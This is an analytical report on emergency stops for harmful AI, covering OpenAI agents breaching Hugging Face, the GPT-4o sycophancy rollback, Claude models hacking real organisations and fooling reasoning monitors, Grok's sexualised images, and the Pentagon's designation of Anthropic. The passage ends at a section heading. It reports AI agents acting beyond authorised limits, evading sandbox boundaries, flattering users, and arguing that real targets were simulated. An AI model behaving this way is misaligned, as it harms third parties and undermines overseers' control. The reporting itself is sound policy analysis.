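The FBI probably heard of the attack first. Hugging Face, which did not yet know who was responsible, said on 16 July that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Reuters' source said Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI got in touch. The date of this contact was still unclear, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, and the FBI declined to comment.

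Even if the FBI had heard on the first day, it would have had less than twelve hours to act. The agents obtained their first secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July and were running commands on the company's servers by 16:07. In that time, investigators would have had to work out that the intruder was an OpenAI model, and officials would have had to find a legal power and reach someone at OpenAI who could act on it.

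They might have identified OpenAI a few days later. When the two companies shared their findings on 20 July, Hugging Face said its investigation had found the name of OpenAI's server. Depending on when Hugging Face found it, an investigator with the same records could have traced the attack to OpenAI before OpenAI did. An order on 17 July would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, but it could have prevented the break-in to OpenAI's cloud systems on 19 July.

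Acting without that clue would have risked a wrongful stop, because the intruder could have been a criminal's agent running on downloaded weights. OpenAI, unlike the state, had the information to stop the test sooner. A legal deadline for reporting incidents might have given the state that information earlier, but only if OpenAI's staff had recognised what they saw in June as something to report.

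*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August and that other state attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. These steps may establish who was at fault, but they came weeks after the tests had ended. A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, also followed the intrusion.

### Who can now stop a test

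As written, OpenAI's new rules address most of these failures. Its most serious alerts now page security and research staff at any hour, and whoever answers can end the experiment. The 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm, described earlier, starts when the page goes out. If this rule had covered the 19 July alert, staff would have had to decide by about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

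It is less clear that the rule would have changed the decision on 27 June. The alert was correct, but it seemed to have an innocent explanation, since the agents were taking a hacking test and were expected to hack. Under a strict reading, the responders would have had to pause the run, because the agents were using the server in ways that nobody had authorised and the alert was therefore not a false positive. A tired engineer on a Saturday could read the rule differently. OpenAI says it is writing a list of behaviours that require escalation, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. Both were happening in June, so the list may matter more than the time limit.

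OpenAI is also building a system that would end a test if nobody answers the page quickly, and it eventually wants software to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person. Another planned tool would let responders halt every run of a given test, or every agent of a given type. That should help them avoid another slow search for remaining copies like the one in July.

The plan also includes a commitment to settle who may pause an activity, isolate a system and approve a restart. Restart approval is easy to neglect, and the events of 7 July suggest that it deserves at least as much care as the power to pause. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI also began introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues. Such a process could have carried the May observation to the people who restarted the tests, if the team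 that made the observation had understood its importance.

These rules suit research particularly well, because a needless pause wastes a few hours of computing and causes some annoyance. They are not good evidence that OpenAI would switch off ChatGPT for everyone based on a half-hour investigation.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's April 2025 withdrawal did involve a public product. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million active users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. The withdrawn update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users whether or not this was good for them. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports of the model supporting delusions and destructive ideas.

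According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the first warning came before the release, when some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who had tried the update liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI then watched user feedback and its own data for two days. It does not say when the first complaint came, but by Sunday the company knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Sam Altman, its chief executive,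 wrote on Tuesday that all free users were back on the old version and that paying users would follow, hopefully later that day.

The first fix came about three days after the first users got the update, and the full withdrawal was complete after about five. Once OpenAI recognised the problem, it acted within hours. Most of the avoidable delay came earlier, when it trusted its measurements over its testers.

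Those measurements were bad at detecting sycophancy. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes helped make the model more agreeable. It also used such ratings to compare the new version with the old one before release. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy at the time, so the testers' unease was the best evidence available. It was easy to overrule because nobody could quantify it.

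OpenAI has since promised to block releases over concerns of this kind even when the numbers look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, let volunteers try an update first.

The withdrawal is a good example of a graduated response. OpenAI reduced the harm with a quick partial fix, then replaced the model without taking ChatGPT offline. The choice was unusually easy because the previous version was ready and users already knew it.

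### How long Anthropic took to find four intrusions

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic began the check on 23 July, found signs that its Claude models might have reached the internet, and stopped all such tests the same day. By 24 July it had identified three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It notified the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed the break-ins.

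The earliest of these intrusions dated from April, so Anthropic took about three months to find it and less than a day to decide to stop. Anthropic deserves credit for deciding quickly, but the decision was easy two days after a rival's public embarrassment. Its first search, of about 141,000 test runs, missed a fourth intrusion from January. Anthropic found that one about seven months later, in August, while gathering records for an outside review. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

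Anthropic had been slow because, as it acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it generally reviewed only a sample of its test records, and did so after the tests. In one of the four cases, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's automatic security systems acted much faster than Anthropic, removing the program after about an hour, although 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic learned of the upload only through its July review.

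The company's first explanation was also too generous. In July it described the intrusions as closer to operational failures, since a configuration error had left internet access open and Claude had apparently believed that its targets were simulated. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September because it now thought that Claude had been too ready to dismiss evidence that the targets were real, and that the company had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. An official judging the danger in early August from the developer's account alone would have underestimated it.

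Anthropic has since added a monitor that blocks suspicious actions in real time and alerts a person, and it reports that the monitor reliably catches the behaviour. A second type of monitor, which reviews the models' reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the argument in Mythos 5's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. OpenAI's new alarms also rely partly on the models' written reasoning, so they may have the same weakness.

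## Grok's sexualised images: national blocks and the company's response

The misuse of Grok in the winter of 2025–26 happened in public, whereas governments knew almost nothing about the runaway tests at OpenAI and Anthropic until the companies disclosed them. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which at the time also owned the social network X. Users on X could tag Grok's account and ask it to alter a photo, and Grok would post the result publicly. In late December 2025, they began asking it in huge numbers to undress women and children in photos. Regulators could see the harm as easily as xAI could, but only xAI could fix the model.

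xAI had some warning, because users were already getting Grok to put women in bikinis and lingerie in May 2025.

### How many images Grok made

Image requests to Grok rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted between then and 8 January, against 311,762 in the previous nine days. They sorted 525,000 of the images with two AI models, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that Grok had posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women, or about 200,000 a day.

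The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk once sued, gave a higher estimate. It judged 65 percent of a random sample of 20,000 images to be sexualised, which implies about three million in total. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated that there were more than 23,000 such images. Its definition of sexualised covered anyone in underwear or swimwear, so some of the three million probably show people who didn't mind. But even if only a tenth of the lower estimate was non-consensual, Grok was posting 20,000 such images a day. By comparison, one of the largest deepfake forums held 43,000 videos at its peak, as Conger and colleagues note.

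### What governments and the company did

| Date (2026) | Governments and regulators | X and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 January | French ministers report the images to prosecutors; Malaysia sends X and xAI a first notice | Grok's account posts that "lapses in safeguards" are being fixed |
| 5 January | Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, gives X until 9 January to explain itself | |
| 6 January | | X's head of product announces record engagement |
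| 8 January | Malaysia sends a second notice | X limits Grok's image-making on X to paying subscribers |
| 10 January | Indonesia blocks Grok | |
| 11 January | Malaysia blocks Grok | |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 13 January | Malaysia announces legal action | |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation | X stops Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing |
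| 16 January | The Philippines blocks Grok | |
| 21 January | The Philippines lifts its block | xAI has promised to remove certain tools |
| 23 January | Malaysia lifts its block | X has confirmed new safeguards |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens a formal investigation | |
| 1 February | Indonesia lifts its block | |
| By 19 March | | xAI limits image-making on Grok's own app and website to paying subscribers |

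### What a state could block and what only xAI could change

Malaysia first tried to work through the developer. Its communications regulator sent notices on 3 and 8 January demanding technical safeguards, according to TechNode Global (2026). X's replies relied mainly on users reporting harmful images, according to SoyaCincau (2026). A victim can only report an image after Grok has posted it, so this did little to prevent harm. The regulator rejected the replies and ordered a block on Grok eight days after its first notice. Indonesia had blocked Grok a day earlier, and its ministry summoned X's officials to discuss the matter, according to The Jakarta Post's *Govt temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images* (2026).

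A national block is a direct channel that works through internet providers, and it is imprecise. Providers can refuse to connect people to Grok's website, but they can't easily pick out Grok's replies on X, which reach users in the same encrypted traffic as everything else there. To remove only those replies, a state needs X's help. Without it, the state has to block all of X, which Malaysia and Indonesia did not do.

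A block also leaves the model unchanged. While Malaysia's block was in force, someone in Paris could still have used Grok to edit a photo of a woman in Kuala Lumpur so that she appeared undressed. Only xAI could retrain Grok to refuse, add a filter that recognised real people, or switch off photo editing. Switching off editing for a week would have been the obvious graduated measure, because Grok would still have answered questions and lawful users would have lost only one feature.

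The blocks lasted five days in the Philippines, 12 in Malaysia and 22 in Indonesia. Malaysia said from the start that it would lift its block once effective safeguards were in place, particularly against content involving women and children (Bernama (2026)). "Effective" is vague, but X knew more about what it had to do than Anthropic did after Lutnick's letter.

Malaysia's gains from its block are less clear. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction on Grok* (2026) reports that the regulator lifted the block after meeting with X, and that the regulator's statement cited X's own confirmation that the measures were in place. Three days later, journalists still reported that X and Grok let users undress people in images without their consent. Malaysian users may have had stricter filters by then, since X had promised to apply some limits only in countries where such images were illegal.

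### Was X slow because the images were good for business?

The claim that developers are reluctant to restrict a commercial product is easier to test here than in most cases, because X's statements and its changes to Grok were public. X first blamed users. A spokesperson said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would be punished as if they had uploaded it (TechSpot, 2026). Musk laughed publicly at a picture of a toaster in a bikini. NPR's Huo described the period before the mid-January changes as weeks of mostly ignoring and mocking critics.

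The first restriction, on 8 January, was a paywall. Conger and colleagues found that it significantly reduced the number of images. But paying subscribers could still use Grok to undress people in images, and Grok's website went on producing far more graphic images for free, according to Futurism. The paywall is mixed evidence of X's motive. X gave up a lot of free traffic, and payment details make abusers easier to trace, but X was also now charging for the feature that people were abusing.

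X made a more serious change on 14 January. It said that Grok's account would no longer edit real people into bikinis and similar clothing, even for subscribers, and that X would geoblock the creation of such images where they were illegal (DW). Gizmodo noted that the rules differed depending on whether a user tagged Grok's account or opened the Grok tab on X. The next day, The Washington Times (2026) cited several reports that the fix was not yet working. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok was largely ignoring requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits did not cover Grok's app or website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

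Some of the old images remained online after the new limits were introduced. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still on X on 15 January.

Both restrictions followed official pressure. The paywall came after the French referral and Malaysia's first notice, a day before Ofcom's deadline and before any country had blocked Grok. The ban on editing came after two countries had blocked Grok and Britain had opened an investigation, on the same day that California opened its own. Britain and California probably worried the company more than the blocks did. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, the British prime minister had said that all options were on the table, and xAI has its headquarters in California. But the timing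 doesn't show which of these pressures caused the changes, because with so many governments complaining, any change X made would have followed some complaint.

X later said that it had "acted promptly" when bad actors found ways to misuse Grok, as quoted in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The timing makes this hard to accept. The ban on editing came two weeks after the surge began, whereas OpenAI made its first fix to the flattering GPT-4o about three days after release. A good filter may well take two weeks to build, but X could have switched the feature off in the meantime. At the average rate above, Grok posted about a million sexualised images of women in the five days between Malaysia's first notice and the paywall.

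There is good evidence that X was reluctant, but weaker evidence that its reasons were commercial. The announcement of record engagement shows that traffic had surged, but it didn't mention the images. Virginia alleges in a lawsuit that the company saw a market opportunity in letting people make such images, but no court has tested this. Thin staffing is another possible explanation. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. That could explain why xAI failed to prepare, but not why it left the feature on when complaints were coming from around the world. Musk also seems to object to this kind of regulation on principle. He said that the British government wanted "any excuse for censorship", and geoblocking images only where they are illegal fits the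 view that everything legal should be allowed.

A regulator deciding whether to wait for a developer doesn't need to establish the developer's motive, because the feature stays on whatever the motive is. But the regulator might be able to change the developer's incentives. The extra traffic came immediately, before the legal costs. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, put the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock-market listing.

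### Objections to national blocks

The Malaysian and Indonesian blocks cut off people who used Grok for homework or coding. Malaysia's regulator called its block preventive and proportionate, and stressed that it was temporary. That justification is reasonable for a 12-day block on a chatbot with many competitors, but it would be weak if hospitals or banks had built their systems on Grok.

Blocks are also easy to evade. Many work by having internet providers refuse to look up a site's address, and in neighbouring Singapore people can reach blocked sites by switching to another lookup service. Anyone determined to make abusive images will learn how. But much of the January wave came from people joining a public craze, and a small obstacle may deter many of them.

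The objection about free expression is more serious, because a block removes lawful speech along with the illegal images. Ofcom answered the general charge of censorship by saying that it "is not a censor" and does not tell platforms which posts to take down (Advanced Television's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). That is a fair defence of its ordinary work, but not of a block, which removes everything. The main protection in Britain is that Ofcom must apply to a court for an order to block a service. The court may grant one only where it is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm to people in the United Kingdom (Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026).

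Malaysia's regulator itself ordered the country's block on Grok. Its complaint covered "grossly offensive" images as well as sexual ones, and an official could stretch "grossly offensive" to include political satire. There is no sign that this happened with Grok. The images were public, so anyone could check the facts behind the order. X also had two chances to reply before the block, so further developer review would probably have found nothing wrong with the order.

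### The investigations in December 2026

Ofcom's investigation has been open for almost eleven months without a provisional finding. Its staff tested Grok on X with their own accounts in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026). In October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. The law requires Ofcom to give X a full opportunity to respond before a final decision, which protects against mistakes but makes the procedure useless as an emergency stop. British law also limits what Ofcom can do about standalone chatbots, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* notes, and people were making the most explicit images on Grok's own website.

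X can act quickly when a demand is specific and easy to meet. During the investigation, Ofcom found that accounts without age verification could sometimes see pornography that X was supposed to hide from them. Ofcom says X made changes immediately when told of the problem.

Ofcom thinks its emergency powers are too slow. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety says that even an interim blocking order requires about as much evidence as a full one (Griffiths, 2026). He suggests letting Ofcom seek an interim order when it has grounds to suspect a breach and the matter is urgent. He also mentions a possible new power, with limits and safeguards, to require a company to take interim action in urgent cases. With such a power, Ofcom could have told X to switch off photo editing in the first week of January. The order would still have depended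 on X obeying it, but X could not have treated it as a request for an explanation.

The European Commission is examining whether X properly assessed the risks of building Grok into its platform, and whether X sent it a risk report before doing so (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk. The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December, the day after a ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect under the EU's AI Act. The Act also contains powers to recall dangerous systems. Vergnolle doubts that new bans will achieve much if regulators don't enforce the rules they already have.

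The problem has shrunk but not gone away. Clubic reported that Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website in June, and that guides to bypassing the restrictions were circulating openly. Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX in November.

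## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic and the speed of the courts

In early 2026, the US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. It had much less evidence to cite than Malaysia and Indonesia, which blocked Grok over images that anyone could look up. The designation was a procurement measure that restricted who could use Claude in government work, and the model remained available to the public throughout. The case is still a useful test of after-the-fact review, because Anthropic sued within days and a federal judge found that the government had probably retaliated against it unlawfully.

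### From a contract dispute to a ban

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which had been using Claude since 2024, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of it. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the private negotiations stayed respectful, and Dario Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

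On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 pm on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. At 3:47 pm the next day, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic.

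Hegseth signed the formal determination afterwards, on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. He relied on two laws with similar purposes. One, known as section 3252, lets him exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges to orders under it go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts.

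### How long each measure lasted

| Date (2026) | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues | Anthropic sues |
| 11 March | | Anthropic asks for an emergency pause |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin blocks the measures, with effect from 2 April | |
| 2 April | The government appeals | |
| 8 April | | The court refuses a pause but speeds up the case |
| 19 May | | The court hears argument |
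| 27 August | Lin rules that the measures were unlawful | |
| 25 September | | The court upholds the exclusion by two votes to one |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

The bans on federal agencies and contractors were in effect for 34 days. Anthropic took ten days to sue, Lin took 17 to rule, and she then delayed her order for seven days so the government could seek relief from a higher court. The government appealed on the seventh day but did not ask for an emergency stay. On 6 April, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Blacklisting Blocked for Now*, the government reported that it had restored access to Anthropic's products and told contractors to reinstate them.

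The exclusion under the 2018 law lasted much longer, because Lin had no power over it. Breaking Defense's *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's technology chief insisted after her ruling that the exclusion still applied. Anthropic could again work with civilian agencies, and contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work, but the Pentagon itself still excluded the company (MeriTalk).

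The D.C. Circuit took 28 days to refuse a pause and, even on an expedited schedule, 200 days from the start of the case to decide it. By 20 November, the exclusion had been in force for 261 days. That day, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

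### What persuaded the judge in California

Retaliation is a form of improper purpose in which an official uses a power meant for one thing, such as preventing sabotage, to punish somebody for something else. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

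In this case officials were unusually open about their motives. In his post, published the day after Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance". The only written justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract with Amodei. He wrote it three days after Hegseth announced the result. One reason Michael gave for treating Anthropic as a growing danger was its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

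Lin also thought that officials had not acted as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he called it a risk. On 4 March, the day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "we are very close here". By April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

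The ban was also far broader than the supposed danger. It covered agencies with no role in national security, and Hegseth had purported to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic even on unrelated business. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) reports that, in her March ruling, Lin said the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command.

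Michael was wrong in his central factual claim, that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. He feared, in effect, an emergency stop by the developer. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. It cannot see what the military asks Claude, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before they install it. Michael repeated the claim in a statement to the court on 17 March but had dropped it by his next statement, a week later. Anthropic could have corrected him before the designation if he had asked.

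The Pentagon skipped checks that might have caught the error. Under its own rules, the under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael did it. Section 3252 also required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. The six identical letters he sent to congressional committees did not discuss any alternatives.

### What the government argued

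The government replied that it would have reached the same view of Anthropic if the company had refused quietly. This argument has some merit, because Hegseth's ultimatum was about contract terms and he did not ask Amodei to stop talking to journalists. Lin answered that the company had worked under similar restrictions for two years without anyone calling it a risk, and that Hegseth first made the threat after the dispute became public.

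Even if the government is right about this, the designation doesn't look much better. If Hegseth feared sabotage, Anthropic's signature on a contract should not have reassured him, because a saboteur would also sign. An official who uses a security label to win a negotiation has an improper purpose, even if he isn't also punishing speech.

The government's better argument concerned future versions of Claude. By the summer its lawyers had stopped relying on remote access and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" an update in ways that tests would miss. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted a version of this argument for the D.C. Circuit. He wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks that the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised by contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The America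 First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the related point that a supplier able to withhold or limit an important technology creates a risk for the military even if it never intends sabotage.

This fear has some basis. The Centers for Disease Control found in 2025 that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, although nobody suggested malice and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. Anthropic openly trains its models to have values, and an army has good reason to want to know what its software will refuse to do. These are reasons to test each version carefully or buy from another company, but they don't support banning the housing finance agency from using Claude.

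The two courts answered partly different questions. Lin considered the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors, while the D.C. Circuit considered only the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain. They also disagreed about what counts as a supply chain risk. Lin read section 3252 as a law against covert acts by an adversary. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the D.C. Circuit for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words described a different kind of threat. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

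It is therefore too early to call the whole designation wrongful. The boycott is the most clearly wrongful part, since the government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised it.

### Why people obeyed before any court ruled

Federal agencies began cutting off Claude within hours of Trump's post. The government's personnel office blocked it that day, and by the following week the nuclear security agency had issued stop-work orders. One of Anthropic's partners, which had been paying it millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation.

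Lin could order agencies to restore access but could not make private customers return. The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) refused the emergency pause but accepted that some of Anthropic's losses would be irreparable, because the company had no evident way to recover the money even if it won.

Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if they stayed in place, so its actual losses were probably smaller. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that the publicity had also brought Anthropic business, with its app reaching second place in the app store. A small company that sold mainly to the government might not have survived the 34 days.

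Contractors had little reason to wait for a judge, because one that ignored Hegseth could lose its Pentagon work without ever learning why, while one that obeyed only had to change its software supplier. They also had no particular interest in defending Anthropic's rights. Several law firms suggested that their clients reconsider their dealings with Anthropic, although Hegseth had no power to forbid those dealings. An order can therefore take effect through third parties even if it would fail in court.

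A developer faces a similar calculation when a state orders it to stop a model. Lin's injunction took effect 24 days after Anthropic filed its lawsuit. The June export control order lasted nearly 19 days, so a lawsuit at the same pace would have brought relief only after the government had lifted the order. If Anthropic had kept the models running in the meantime, it would have risked criminal penalties. A company may therefore sensibly comply even if it is certain that it will win in court.

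American judges can act faster than this, issuing a temporary restraining order within a day or two in urgent cases. But a judge moving that quickly has to rely on whatever each side can write overnight, and in March the government abandoned its main factual claim only after two weeks of litigation.

### Should courts defer in an emergency?

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that judges should largely defer to the executive in an emergency. They accept that officials make mistakes but argue that judges are unlikely to do better, because judges know less about the threat, cannot easily handle secret intelligence and work too slowly. They also doubt that frightened governments systematically overreact. On this view, strict review delays useful measures without reliably preventing bad ones.

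The D.C. Circuit reasoned similarly in April. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, and sided with the military.

The argument from speed is weak in this case. Hegseth required Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months, which is strange if he thought the company might sabotage an operation. He could reply that even an urgent danger can take months to remove when the software is in classified systems. But he could have given Anthropic two days to answer Michael's memo without delaying the removal. Secrecy was no obstacle to this either, since the government later filed its entire record in public.

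The argument from information is more mixed. The Pentagon knew far more than any judge about what it needed from its software, but Anthropic knew more about how Claude worked. Posner and Vermeule compare what officials know with what judges know. A lawsuit also gives judges the other party's information, which is how the court learned that Anthropic had no remote switch.

Deference makes most sense for the narrowest part of the dispute, the Pentagon's choice of suppliers. Lin accepted this and made clear in the injunction that the Pentagon did not have to use Claude (Lin, 2026). Deference makes much less sense for a government-wide ban. Posner and Vermeule could fairly point out that two courts spent six months on the matter and reached opposite results, which is embarrassing for the courts but is not evidence that Hegseth was right.

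Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, would limit emergency powers through deadlines and votes in Congress. "The Emergency Constitution" (2004) proposes letting the president use emergency powers alone for only a week or two. The powers would then lapse unless a majority of Congress renewed them for about two months. Another two months would take 60 percent, the next two 70 percent, and every renewal after that 80 percent. Because the threshold rises, the president's own party could not keep an emergency going by itself for long.

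Under this rule, Trump's ban would have lapsed by 13 March, 20 days before Lin's injunction took effect, unless Congress had voted for it. By 25 September, when the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion, the government would have needed the support of 80 percent of Congress, which is hard to imagine in such a partisan dispute. Anthropic would not have had to prove anything about Hegseth's motives. The actual designation had no end date, and it was up to Anthropic to get it removed.

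Ackerman's rule would not have helped in the first two weeks, when agencies dropped Claude and customers became alarmed. He also designed it for the aftermath of a major terrorist attack, when the government may detain people on suspicion, and few people would want Congress to vote on every military supplier.

The 80 percent rule creates a more serious problem if the order really is an emergency stop, because just over a fifth of the legislators could bring a dangerous model back into service by refusing to renew the order. Ackerman could assume that the shock of an attack would fade over a few months, but a model that can help people break into hospitals is just as dangerous after eight months, unless somebody has fixed it.

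## Stock markets: automatic halts agreed in advance

A judge who can block an unlawful order within a day is still far too slow for a stock market, where a faulty program can bankrupt a firm before its lawyers can meet. Regulators, exchanges and brokers therefore make much of the decision in advance, agreeing on the numerical limits that will stop trading and how long each halt will last. The American broker Knight Capital showed in 2012 what can happen to a firm that has not set such limits in advance.

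### How Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) started a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had written new code to take part. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), later investigated and set out its findings in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

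The new code ran on Knight's router, the system that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The code reused a software switch that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not test the function again. After that change, Power Peg would send orders without end if activated.

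In late July 2012 a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

At 8:01 am on 1 August, 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system at Knight began emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the opening, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth turned 212 ordinary customer orders into four million trades in 154 stocks.

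When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one of Knight's accounts. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders, and the monitoring screen did not display the limit. Knight knew how to build such a control, because one of its trading groups had software that shut down certain strategies when they lost too much.

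The exchange noticed too, and its chief executive said it contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening, according to Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*. A press report quoted on Slashdot says the exchange first called at about 9:35 and called several times before it decided to shut the firm off. If so, the exchange was waiting for a diagnosis that Knight could not give.

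Knight's staff looked through eight sets of software before they found the cause, according to Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software*. The router stayed connected to the market while they searched. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made things worse, because new orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

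Knight could have disconnected the router without diagnosing the fault. It would have lost some business that morning, but the faulty trading cost it an average of more than $10 million a minute. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. OpenAI's on-call staff lacked similar guidance in June 2026, although they had a more innocent explanation for what they saw.

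Very little of the damage was reversible. The NYSE cancelled trades in only six of roughly 148 affected stocks, according to IEEE Spectrum's *“Technology Issue” Roils Stock Market*. In Financial Planning's *Schapiro*, SEC chair Mary Schapiro said she saw no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's mistakes. Knight survived through a $400 million rescue that gave most of the company to new investors.

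### What the market access rule requires of a broker

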